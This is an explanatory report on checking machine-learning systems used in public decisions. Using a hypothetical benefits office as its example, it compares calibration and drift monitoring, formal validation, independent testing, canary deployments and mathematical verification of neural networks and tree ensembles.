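# Independent testing and formal validation of machine-learning systems used in high-stakes public decisions

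## What each kind of check can and cannot show

Public bodies use machine-learning systems, programs that derive their own rules from past examples, to help decide whom to investigate for fraud, whom the police should stop and who receives a service. Some of these are high-criticality systems, meaning that their errors can seriously harm a person's rights, liberty, income or safety. Officials need to know whether such a system works well enough, both before and during its use. They can monitor its scores for changes, test it on cases from outside its training data, have outsiders test it, try to prove mathematically that it has a certain property, or let it decide a few real cases under close watch. These checks differ widely in cost and in what they can show.

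*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), arranges most of these checks in order of strength. It sorts AI systems into four tiers, from R1 (low risk) to R4 (critical), and matches each tier with checks on technical robustness. Robustness here means a system's ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs, conditions or users differ from those in development. At R1, teams evaluate the system offline, on stored data. At R2, they also check calibration (whether predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies) and drift (whether the inputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers, have changed over time). CDDO expects formal validation and a canary deployment at R3, and an independent test campaign at R4. The step from R2 to R3 matters most because it changes the kind of evidence as well as the amount.

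### An example: the benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 50,000 applications a year, of which 2,500 (5%) contain a serious error. The office cannot investigate every application, so it trains a model on past cases to estimate the probability that each one contains a serious error. Staff then investigate the applications with the highest probabilities.

Suppose the office has time for 5,000 investigations a year. If it picked applications at random, it would find about 250 of the errors. Suppose 1,500 of the 5,000 applications the model flags contain errors. Its precision, the share of flagged applications that contain an error, is then 30%, and its recall, the share of all errors that it catches, is 60%. The office also investigates 3,500 people whose applications contain no error, and it misses 1,000 errors.

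Accuracy, the share of all applications that the model sorts correctly, is a bad measure here because a model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate, compared with 91% for the model just described. In *Validation and verification* (2025), the College of Policing tells police forces in England and Wales not to use accuracy when predicting rare events, and to weigh precision and recall by the harm that each kind of mistake does.

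### Verification and validation

In engineering, verification means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking it against the need it should meet. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, an introductory guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, gives the usual summaries of the two, "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard*, released in July 2025, makes the same distinction, using definitions from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989. Both activities require objective evidence, but only validation concerns a specific intended use.

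A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the benefits office specifies a model that predicts which applications its investigators would have marked as faulty, answers within a second and ignores nationality. Testers confirm all of this, so the model passes verification. But if past investigators looked hardest at self-employed applicants, their records show many errors in that group partly because they checked it more closely. A model that reproduces those records will send investigators back to the same group. Validation can expose the fault, provided the testers use a better reference standard, meaning the answers they treat as correct when scoring the outputs. For instance, experienced staff could re-examine a random sample of applications from scratch. Machine-learning practitioners commonly call the reference answers "ground truth", which hides the possibility that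 they are wrong, but the ISO definition of the term includes a warning that they need not match the real world.

"Validation" has another meaning that causes trouble in procurement. Machine-learning engineers set aside a "validation dataset" to compare candidate models during development, so a supplier who reports 92% on validation data has not shown that the product suits any particular purpose. "Calibration" also has more than one meaning. When the Digital Transformation Agency requires "calibration testing", it means measuring performance under various operating or installation conditions and checking that the system rejects out-of-range settings, much as one would with a measuring instrument. It does not mean checking whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

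### The two senses of "formal"

To a test manager, a formal test is an official one with consequences. The Digital Transformation Agency calls testing formal when the team has fixed the system's version and will use the outcome to decide whether to deploy it. Any earlier testing is informal, however careful. Formal validation is formal in this sense. It is a documented trial of a fixed version for a stated use, against criteria the office set beforehand, and it ends in a decision on whether to deploy.

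Each acceptance criterion is a result that the system must reach to pass. The benefits office might require version 3 of its model to reach 60% recall and 30% precision on last year's applications when staff use it to choose 5,000 applications a year. If version 3 reaches only 55% recall, it does not go live. The office has to set these criteria before the test, because once it has seen the 55%, it can easily persuade itself that 55% is enough.

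Mathematicians and computer scientists use "formal method" to mean a proof. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, uses "formal verification" to mean establishing whether a system satisfies specific requirements, "often using formal mathematical methods and proofs". The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* omits the word "often" and lists performance testing, which checks a system against quantitative requirements set in advance, as a separate technique.

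The College of Policing uses the term "formal verification" differently. In its guidance, formal verification "involves 'lab' testing" on data that the developers did not use for training. For more information, the guidance refers readers to DSIT's introduction, which defines the term by way of proofs. Under the College's usage, a tool can pass formal verification without anyone having proved anything about it. A chief constable, who has to sign off any decision to deploy such a tool, therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether a proof exists.

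We use "formal verification" as DSIT does, to mean a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. No trial can match that coverage. If the benefits office's form had only 40 yes-or-no questions, applicants could fill it in about 1.1 trillion ways, and at 50,000 applications a year the office would need some 22 million years to see them all. The Digital Transformation Agency says that full test coverage of an AI system may not be viable, and suggests sampling from the possible combinations. A proof can cover all of them, but only for a property that someone can write down exactly, such as "changing the postcode alone never moves the score by more than two points". A proof about the model cannot establish whether an applicant has misreported her income, because that depends on what she actually earned, so a model with many proven properties could still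 be poor at finding errors.

### Six checks compared

Two of the stronger checks are independent test campaigns and canary deployments. An independent test campaign is a planned series of tests by a body that neither built the system nor depends on the system being approved. This is much stricter than the Australian requirement that testers and developers have "a degree of independence from each other", which two teams under one manager could meet. In a canary deployment, the office lets a new version decide a small share of live cases, with a rule for withdrawing it. Withdrawing it and going back to the previous system or procedure is called a rollback.

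An office can also put a shadow run before the canary, in which the model scores live applications but staff do not act on the scores. The College of Policing uses "beta testing" for a similar step, in which officers may try a tool on live data as long as its outputs do not affect the public. CDDO, however, uses "beta" for the phase in which a service meets real users and real constraints. A police tool and a benefits tool that have both "completed beta" may therefore have gone through quite different processes.

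| Check | Question it answers | Data needed | When | Who does it | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration check | Do applications with a score of 20% contain errors about 20% of the time? | Scores and confirmed outcomes, including some for low-scoring applications | Before launch, then at intervals | The team that runs the model | Keep the scores, correct them, or look for a cause |
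| Drift check | Have the applications changed, or the link between their contents and errors? | Recent and baseline inputs and scores; fresh outcomes to detect a changed link | Continuously in live use | The team that runs the model, with automatic alerts | Carry on, investigate, or retrain |
| Formal validation | Is this version fit for this use? | Unseen cases that resemble live ones, with a reference standard | Before launch and after a material change | Testers separate from the developers; a senior official decides | Deploy, deploy with conditions, or refuse |
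| Formal verification | Does the property hold for every input in the set? | The model's internals and an exact statement of the property; no sample of cases | Before launch, on the frozen version | Specialists in mathematical proof | Rely on the property, or repair the model |
| Independent test campaign | Does the system perform as claimed when outsiders design the tests? | Cases new to the developer; access to the system and its records | Before launch, and again at re-certification | An outside body | Approve, restrict or refuse, on the outside body's report |
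| Canary deployment | Does the new version hold up when it decides real cases? | Live cases, their outcomes, and similar cases under the old procedure | At the release of each version | Operational staff | Widen the share, hold it, or roll back |

### Change from a baseline, and grounds for acceptance

Drift checks compare the system today with an accepted baseline. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), the testing framework of a cross-government group of UK testers, gives two examples. One check raises an alert when the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data exceeds a threshold, and the other does so when the model's acceptance rate moves by more than a set percentage. An alert shows that something has changed, but the absence of one is reassuring only if the baseline was good. If the benefits model had missed most errors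 in housing claims since its first day, every drift measure could stay within bounds for years.

Good calibration is weak evidence for accepting a model, even though teams can check it against real outcomes before launch. Since 5% of applications contain a serious error, a model that gives every application a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it cannot tell one application from another. Good calibration does mean that a model's scores can be read as probabilities, and a loss of calibration is a valuable warning once an office has accepted a model.

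Formal validation, formal verification, independent campaigns and canary deployments supply that missing evidence, but the evidence has limits. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) stresses that robustness is specific to conditions, so a system that withstands one sort of change may fail under another. It therefore calls for any claim of robustness to identify the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. "Version 3 keeps a recall of 60% when the share of self-employed applicants doubles" meets this requirement and can be tested, unlike "The model is robust". For a public office, the relevant conditions are its operating conditions, meaning the population, inputs, settings and staff procedures under which it will use the system.

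A validation also applies only to the version of a system that was tested. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) in effect objects to formal validation as such, on the grounds that AI systems change throughout their lives and so have no "final version" to validate against. That is true, but it is a stronger reason not to treat a validation as permanent than not to do one. The College of Policing has police forces lock a tool before it enters the operational environment, develop the next version in the background, and then test that version too. CDDO likewise has teams at R3 repeat the full evaluation whenever they retrain a model. The objection is stronger for systems that go on learning in use, since their behaviour can change while the version number stays the same. For these systems, the Digital Transformation Agency calls for more rigorous monitoring after deployment.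 How to do that monitoring well is still unsettled, and NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reports repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

### How much checking a system needs

Nobody proposes all six checks for every system. The basic reason, according to Dstl, is that more assurance takes more evidence, which costs more money, so the amount of evidence should be proportionate to the risk. Risk here includes exposure. A model that scores 50,000 applications a year for five years handles 250,000, so even a rare fault will affect many people.

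The UK testing framework makes this a rule of proportionality. Teams first classify the system by its effect on legal rights, its effect on safety, the scale of its use and the novelty of the technology. Boban reserves exhaustive testing, "possibly including formal verification or external audits", for high-risk systems, such as those that could endanger lives or lead to legal determinations about individuals. Lower-risk tools get lighter checks, which still cover every relevant aspect of quality. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) introduced the framework as a baseline for departments to adapt. Because of the word "possibly", a department could judge its system high-risk, commission neither a formal proof nor an outside audit, and still comply with the rule.

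CDDO's tiers are more definite, since they name the check that goes with each level. The stronger checks add to the routine ones rather than replacing them. CDDO requires a plan for monitoring and drift for live deployments at every tier, and at R4 it also calls for formal validation and a canary deployment alongside independent assurance.

It is hard to tell which tier the benefits office belongs in. CDDO lists "benefits triage" as an example of R3, but it also puts statutory functions and vulnerable cohorts in R4, and a benefits office could easily have both. At R3, the office must formally validate its model and use a canary release, all of which its own staff can do. R4 requires an outside body to run a test campaign. CDDO makes the service or product owner accountable for choosing the tier.

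## The case for calibration and drift checks

The benefits office has to monitor its model whichever of CDDO's tiers it picks, and it has good reason to rely heavily on that monitoring. A test before launch covers one set of cases at one time. Suppose version 3 passes its formal validation in January with a recall of 60%. In April the government changes the rules on housing costs, applicants start to make new kinds of mistake, and recall falls to 40%. At that rate the office would miss another 500 errors a year, and staff could not tell this from the January test report. Calibration and drift checks can run on all 50,000 applications, mostly with data the office already holds, and they cost little once someone has written the code.

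Banks rely on such checks for their credit scorecards, the models that estimate the chance that a customer will default. The main reason is that defaults take time to appear, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). A bank that lends to 100 people with an average risk of 5% expects five of them to default over the next 12 months, but it can't check that figure until the 12 months are over. In the meantime, it checks whether its customers still resemble the people whose records it used to build the model. US regulators endorse the practice. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a set of non-binding principles. It describes routinely comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and evaluating whether the model still performs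 as expected when products, clients or markets change.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, the office sorts applications into groups by score. In each group, it compares the average predicted risk with the share of applications that contained a serious error. The table shows this comparison for the office's model, on the unrealistic assumption that the office eventually learns which of all 50,000 applications contained a serious error. Staff investigate the top two groups, which hold the 5,000 applications with the highest scores.

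| Score group | Applications | Average predicted risk | Actual errors | Observed share | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25,000 | 1% | 250 | 1% | 0 |
| Low | 10,000 | 2% | 250 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 4% | 500 | 5% | 1 |
| High | 3,000 | 25% | 600 | 20% | 5 |
| Highest | 2,000 | 60% | 900 | 45% | 15 |

A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with the predicted risk along the bottom and the observed share up the side. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the two highest groups fall below it, so the model overstates the risk of the people whom staff investigate. An official who suspends payments at a predicted risk of 60% would be acting on an actual risk of 45%. The same problem arises when an office uses confidence scores to decide which cases a human should review. Amsterdam's model for selecting welfare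 applications to investigate was also badly calibrated.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |p − o|

Here n is the number of applications in a group, N is the total, p is the average predicted risk and o is the observed share. For the benefits model, the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.04 × 15, or 1.2 percentage points. The total is small only because the group with the 15-point gap contains just 4% of applications. It also depends on how the office draws the groups. If the office put all 50,000 applications into one group, the average prediction would be 5.6% against an observed 5%, and the ECE would halve to 0.6 points without any change to the model.

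The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each prediction and what happened:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

In this formula, p is an application's score, and y is 1 if the application contains an error and 0 if it does not. An application with a score of 60% adds 0.16 to the sum if it contains an error and 0.36 if it does not, so a lower Brier score is better. If every application had its group's average score, the benefits model would have a Brier score of 0.0399.

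The model that gives every application a score of 5% is useless for choosing whom to investigate, yet its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal and its ECE is zero, lower than the benefits model's. Its Brier score is 0.0475, which is worse than the benefits model's, because the Brier score also measures how well a model separates risky cases from safe ones. An office that reports only the ECE could therefore prefer the useless model.

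The office can easily correct the benefits model's calibration by replacing 60% with 45%, 25% with 20%, and so on. This reduces the ECE to zero and slightly improves the Brier score, to 0.0388. But the order of the applications stays the same, so staff investigate the same 5,000 people and find the same 1,500 errors. An office that reads its scores as probabilities needs good calibration much more than one that only works down a ranked list.

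### Measuring drift

Drift in the inputs is easier to detect than drift in the relation between inputs and correct answers. A check on the inputs can show that more self-employed people are applying, but it will miss a new housing rule that makes more of the model's answers wrong while the applicants and what they enter on the form stay the same. Similarly, du Pisanie and colleagues point out that inflation can make it harder for people to repay their debts while the data in a debt-collection model look stable.

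The usual measure of input drift in banking is the population stability index (PSI). The office divides an input into bins and compares the share of recent cases in each bin (a) with the share in the baseline data (e):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose the office sorts baseline applicants into fifths by declared earnings, and then finds that recent applicants earn less.

| Declared earnings | Baseline share (e) | Recent share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
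|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Second fifth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Middle fifth | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth fifth | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Highest fifth | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| PSI | | | 0.135 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI under 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher calls for action. The office would record a moderate change in earnings. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that these cut-offs have no statistical justification because they ignore the number of cases and bins. Ba builds on a correction by Yurdakul and Naranjo. The office multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m), where n is the number of baseline cases and m is the number of recent ones, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, which is a standard way to measure how much counts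 vary by chance. With five bins, chance alone produces a result above about 9.5 only 5% of the time.

The correction makes a large difference. If the office compares 4,000 recent applications with a baseline of 50,000, a PSI of 0.135 gives a result of about 500, which is far too large to be due to chance. If a small branch finds the same PSI in 50 applications, the result is 6.8, which could easily be due to chance. But with 4,000 applications, even a PSI of 0.003 would be statistically significant, and a change that small doesn't justify retraining a model. The office can use the test to rule out chance, but it still has to judge whether the change is big enough to matter.

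Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often false alarms occur when a team ignores sample size. He simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift, drawing each day's cases from the reference data, and set the PSI alarm at 0.2. With 50 cases a day, the alarm went off on all 30 days. With 150 it went off on about 12 days, with 200 on 1.6 days, and with 300 on none. Much of this is predictable, because with ten bins and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 for each input. The benefits office receives roughly 200 applications per working day, so it would do better to run the check weekly.

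Singh had better results with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions and allows for the number of cases. It averaged less than half a day of false alarms per 30 days at every batch size, and it detected up to 90% of the days with drift when he shifted the ages in the data. He reports that a stricter threshold cut false alarms substantially, but his detailed counts for this test are the same with either threshold.

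Repeating even a sound test makes a false alarm more likely. If the office runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential methods correct for this, and one family of them treats monitoring as a betting game. A program starts with a notional £1 and repeatedly bets that the data have changed, at odds that would be fair if they had not. If nothing has changed, the chance that the balance ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20, however long monitoring continues. The office can check the balance every day and raise the alarm if it reaches £20.

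*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) develops a version that controls the average time until a false alarm and learns from incoming cases what sort of change to bet on. It could be set up with as few as 30 normal cases. On three real datasets, including one from an AI scribe in clinical use, the adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. Detection speeds should be compared across papers with care, though. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks have no consistent rule for which alarms count as detecting a given drift, or for how to treat repeated alarms. A researcher who allows a longer window after each drift can end up counting late or accidental alarms as successes.

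### Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

Much drift is harmless. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a warning sign. If a new lender then looks up every potential customer for marketing, they all gain an enquiry and appear riskier, although their real risk hasn't changed. The office wants an alarm that goes off when the model gets worse, preferably before the true outcomes are known.

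Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, propose D3M, a method that uses no true answers after launch. They train a model so that they can draw many slightly different versions of it, all broadly consistent with the training data. They then take repeated samples of normal cases and record the largest share of each sample on which any version disagrees with the main model. After launch, they compute the same figure for new cases and raise an alarm if it is higher than nearly all the recorded ones. The idea is that when versions that agree on familiar cases disagree on new ones, the training data probably do not determine the answers for the new cases.

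The monitoring method D3M was tested on hospital records, with models that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. Another model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52. When older patients were added to the data it was used on, its accuracy fell, and D3M detected the drop about as well as the best rival methods. D3M was erratic with small samples. Given 50 cases from a heart-disease dataset on which a model's accuracy was known to have fallen, it raised the alarm 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

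A method that uses only the inputs cannot detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and answers, because the new cases look exactly like the old ones. The new housing rule could be such a change, and the office would need at least some true answers to detect it.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to monitor a model's error when few cases have true answers. A second model guesses the answers for the many unlabelled cases. The method uses the cases with true answers to measure how far those guesses distort the estimated error, then corrects the overall estimate. It raises an alarm only when the average error since launch is clearly above its earlier level plus a tolerance, and it caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

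An image-recognition experiment used one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The model's true error passed the limit at step 600. The paper's method raised the alarm at about step 760, a method that used only the labelled cases did so at about step 800, and a label-free method never did. The gain was modest and came with a permitted false-alarm chance of 25%. The paper's method also tracks the average error since launch, so a long period of good performance would dilute a recent decline.

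### Late and missing outcomes

The correct answers needed to check predictions often arrive well after the predictions are made. If the benefits office needs six months to complete an investigation, it will have processed another 25,000 applications before it can score this week's predictions. Input checks can reveal some problems during that wait, with the limits just described.

The office investigates only the 5,000 highest-scoring applications, so in practice it can fill in only the bottom two rows of its calibration table. The 1,000 errors among the other 45,000 applications do not appear in its records. If errors in the lowest-scoring group doubled from 250 to 500, the model would be getting worse, but the precision of the investigations and the calibration of the scores that staff can check would not change. Zhang and colleagues' method would not help, because its guarantee requires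 the labelled cases to be randomly sampled from current cases, and the office picked its cases for their high scores.

The remedy is to investigate some applications at random, whatever their scores. This is expensive, requires many cases, and imposes investigations on people nobody suspects. A random sample of 1,000 of the 45,000 low-scoring applications would turn up about 22 errors in a normal year, and about 28 in the year when errors in the lowest group doubled. The office could not tell those two years apart with any confidence.

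### Small groups hidden in averages

Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 applications in the "High" group come from full-time carers, and that only six of these contain a serious error. The model predicts a risk of about 25% for the carers, but the true figure is 2%, so staff investigate 294 carers who have made no serious error. For the whole group, the reliability diagram still shows a predicted risk of 25% against an actual rate of 20%, a gap that many offices would tolerate.

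The office can check each group separately if it knows which groups to look at and has enough cases in each. Choosing an alarm threshold is still difficult. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring clinical risk models across patient groups, tried one threshold on three cohorts. All 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed detections came from another. It recommends no default threshold. An office would have to decide what false-alarm rate it can accept, tune the threshold on its own population, and retune it when that population changes. A threshold high enough to eliminate false alarms also delays detection, so a degraded model goes on scoring people while the evidence builds up.

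### A well-calibrated model with the wrong target

All these checks compare a model's predictions with the outcome its developers chose to predict, so a model can pass every check even if they chose badly. The best-known example comes from US health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such algorithm's scores for patients at a large academic hospital, along with its inputs and the patients' later costs and health. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

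The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. It did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues checked its calibration across race by comparing the average outcomes of Black and White patients with the same score. Costs were roughly equal. In the top 5% of scores, care cost $35,541 on average for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

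This is because the hospital system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and mistrust in dealings with doctors. An accurate forecast of cost was therefore bound to understate Black patients' need. To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

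Doctors, who had the final say on many enrolments, corrected little of this bias. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Changing what the model predicted had a much larger effect. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black if it predicted chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Predicting a combination of cost and health instead then reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

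A dashboard comparing predicted with actual costs would never have shown a problem with the model. The benefits office runs the same risk of missing a problem if it checks its scores against its investigators' past decisions.

### Why the office should monitor anyway

A defender of monitoring can accept these criticisms and reply that each fault calls for another check. The health-care study even supports this defence, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias with a calibration check that used illness, rather than cost, as the outcome. An office can also investigate a random sample, report results by group, and have experienced staff re-examine cases from scratch.

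Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, makes a different complaint, that monitoring shows how a system behaves but seldom determines whether it should stay in use. Alsayed is affiliated with an AI assurance firm, which has a commercial interest in this claim, but the point is fair. An alarm protects nobody if staff have no rule for responding to it. An office can write that rule in advance, but it would still need the alarm to apply it.

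Public guidance already combines the two kinds of evidence. The UK testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, puts scheduled re-tests and periodic audits alongside continuous monitoring. The Federal Reserve generally expects banks to validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes them start sooner, it suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until the validation is complete. Testing also depends on monitoring. The benefits office's January test, however thorough and independent, contained no applications from April, so the office would still need monitoring, with some randomly chosen investigations, to discover that the new housing rules had cut the model's recall.

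## The case for mathematical proof

Monitoring and testing only cover cases that somebody has seen, while formal verification also covers cases that have never come up. This matters most for unusual cases, because the model had few of them to learn from and a test sample will contain few that could reveal its errors.

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, trained a model on 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where the 2011 earthquake had made the ground slide sideways. The model classified 82.5% of the test sites correctly. But it also predicted sliding at some points that were more than 2.5 km from any river bank or similar drop and had shaken only weakly, where engineers would expect none. Only four sites in the data fitted that description, so a test on randomly chosen sites had little chance of exposing the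 fault, but a verifier found it within a second.

Deliberately searching for faults helps, but it can still miss them. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) compared a verifier with four tools that look for unfair decisions by trying inputs. In one model, which used law students' records, changing only the student's race changed the prediction for 0.09% of possible inputs. (Some of the paper's tables label this attribute as age, but the paper lists race and gender as the protected attributes for these data.) Two of the four tools found no such case in an hour, while the verifier found all of them in under four minutes.

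The most ambitious proposal is in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes that AI systems have a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee rests on a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

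Other supporters want proofs about the model alone, which are much easier to get. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, built a general-purpose verifier because models often have to meet fairness or legal requirements. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) points to aviation, where guidelines already describe how to apply formal methods to safety-critical software. It suggests that models built from decision trees may be a better choice than neural networks when verifiability is important.

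### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a model, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to show that no input in the set breaks the property. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) explains the two standard terms for judging verifiers, soundness and completeness. A sound verifier reports that a property holds only if it does. A verifier that is also complete will settle every question correctly, given enough time and computing power.

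A very small neural network is enough to show the method. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. This network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

Suppose y is a payment, and the office wants a proof that it is never negative. The simplest approach, interval bounds, is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. Since y is h1 minus h2, it must lie between −1 and 2. This bound is correct, but it does not prove that y is never negative.

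In fact y can never be −1. That would require h1 to be 0 while h2 is 1, but h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then h2 is 0 as well. Interval bounds miss this because they keep only the range of each quantity, not the dependence of h1 and h2 on the same inputs.

Better verifiers pass formulas forward as well as ranges, a technique called linear bound propagation. Since x1 + x2 is never negative, h1 is exactly x1 + x2. ReLU has a bend at zero, so no single straight line matches h2, but h2 never exceeds (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Subtracting that from h1 shows that y is at least 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5. The lowest value of this formula is −0.5, when both inputs are 0. This improves on the earlier bound of −1 but is still not enough.

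The verifier splits the problem at the bend, according to the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 is x1 − x2, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2, which cannot be negative. If x1 is smaller than x2, then h2 is 0, so y = x1 + x2, which also cannot be negative. These two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. If the office had asked for a payment of at least 0.1, the verifier would have returned a counterexample, x1 = x2 = 0, for which the payment is 0.

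Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, since they can fail to confirm a true property. Splitting the problem into cases makes the method complete but can be extremely slow, because each ReLU that could be active or inactive doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 such ReLUs could have more than 10^90 cases. Practical tools therefore compute bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose, a method called branch and bound.

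### Verifying trees and additive models

Application forms produce tables of data. Zhao and colleagues note that practitioners often prefer tree ensembles to neural networks for such data. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the rent is above £1,000, and ends in a number. An ensemble adds up or averages the numbers from many trees.

Suppose the law forbids the office to investigate anyone over 80 because of a score, and the office flags an application when its total is above 0. The first tree gives −0.3 to applicants aged 75 or over and +0.2 to everyone else. The second gives +0.4 if the rent is above £1,000 a month and −0.1 otherwise. To check the model against the law, a verifier looks for an applicant over 80 with a total above 0. The first tree gives everyone over 80 −0.3, so their total is either −0.4 or +0.1. An 81-year-old who pays £1,100 a month in rent is therefore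 a counterexample.

For a rule this simple, the office would do better to add a line of ordinary code that removes everyone over 80 before the model scores them. Proof is more useful for rules that depend on how the model combines many answers.

The same method applies to a real ensemble, which may have 100 trees or more. The questions divide the possible inputs into a finite number of boxes, and every input in a box gets the same score. The verifier writes the trees as a logical formula, adds the condition "and the rule is broken", and passes the result to an SMT solver. This program determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. If they can, the solver returns an example of the rule being broken; otherwise, it has proved that the rule always holds.

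| Property | Exact statement for the benefits model | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| A favourable fact never raises the risk | If two applications differ only in that one has a confirmed income, that one's score is no higher | Two applications, otherwise identical, where the one with confirmed income scores higher |
| A protected attribute alone never changes the decision | Two applications that differ only in nationality get the same decision | Two applications, otherwise identical, where staff investigate only one |
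| The model never breaks a legal rule | It flags nobody over 80 | One flagged application from someone over 80 |

Properties that compare two applications take longer to check because the formula has to contain the model twice. Kumar needed 480 seconds to prove directly that stronger shaking never lowered the predicted risk in an ensemble of 100 trees. Checking the trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds in all. If no tree's output ever falls as the shaking increases, the total can't fall either. But finding a tree whose output does fall doesn't disprove the property, because the other trees may offset it.

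The shortcut also suits additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. Officials can see from the curves how each input affects the score. They could still miss a broken rule, because several small contributions can together push a score past the threshold.

### What researchers have proved

Kumar tested four rules on models of the Christchurch data. One was the rule about shaking, and another required the model never to predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 m deep. The other two combined several conditions, such as distance from a river bank and weak shaking. Some of the models were trained with constraints that let a given input push the prediction in only one direction.

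| Model | Accuracy on test sites | Rules proved, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraints | 82.5% | 0 |
| Boosted trees, constraints on three inputs | 69.3% | 1 |
| Additive model, no constraints | 80.1% | 0 |
| Additive model, constraint on shaking only | 70.5% | 1 |
| Additive model, constraints on all four inputs | 67.2% | 3 |

About 58% of the sites had not slid, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 58% of the time. Fully constraining the additive model removed more than half of its accuracy advantage over that baseline. The constrained model also still narrowly broke the groundwater rule, giving a 50.3% probability of sliding at a depth of 5.003 m. Forcing the predicted risk to fall as the groundwater gets deeper doesn't guarantee that it falls far enough to satisfy the rule.

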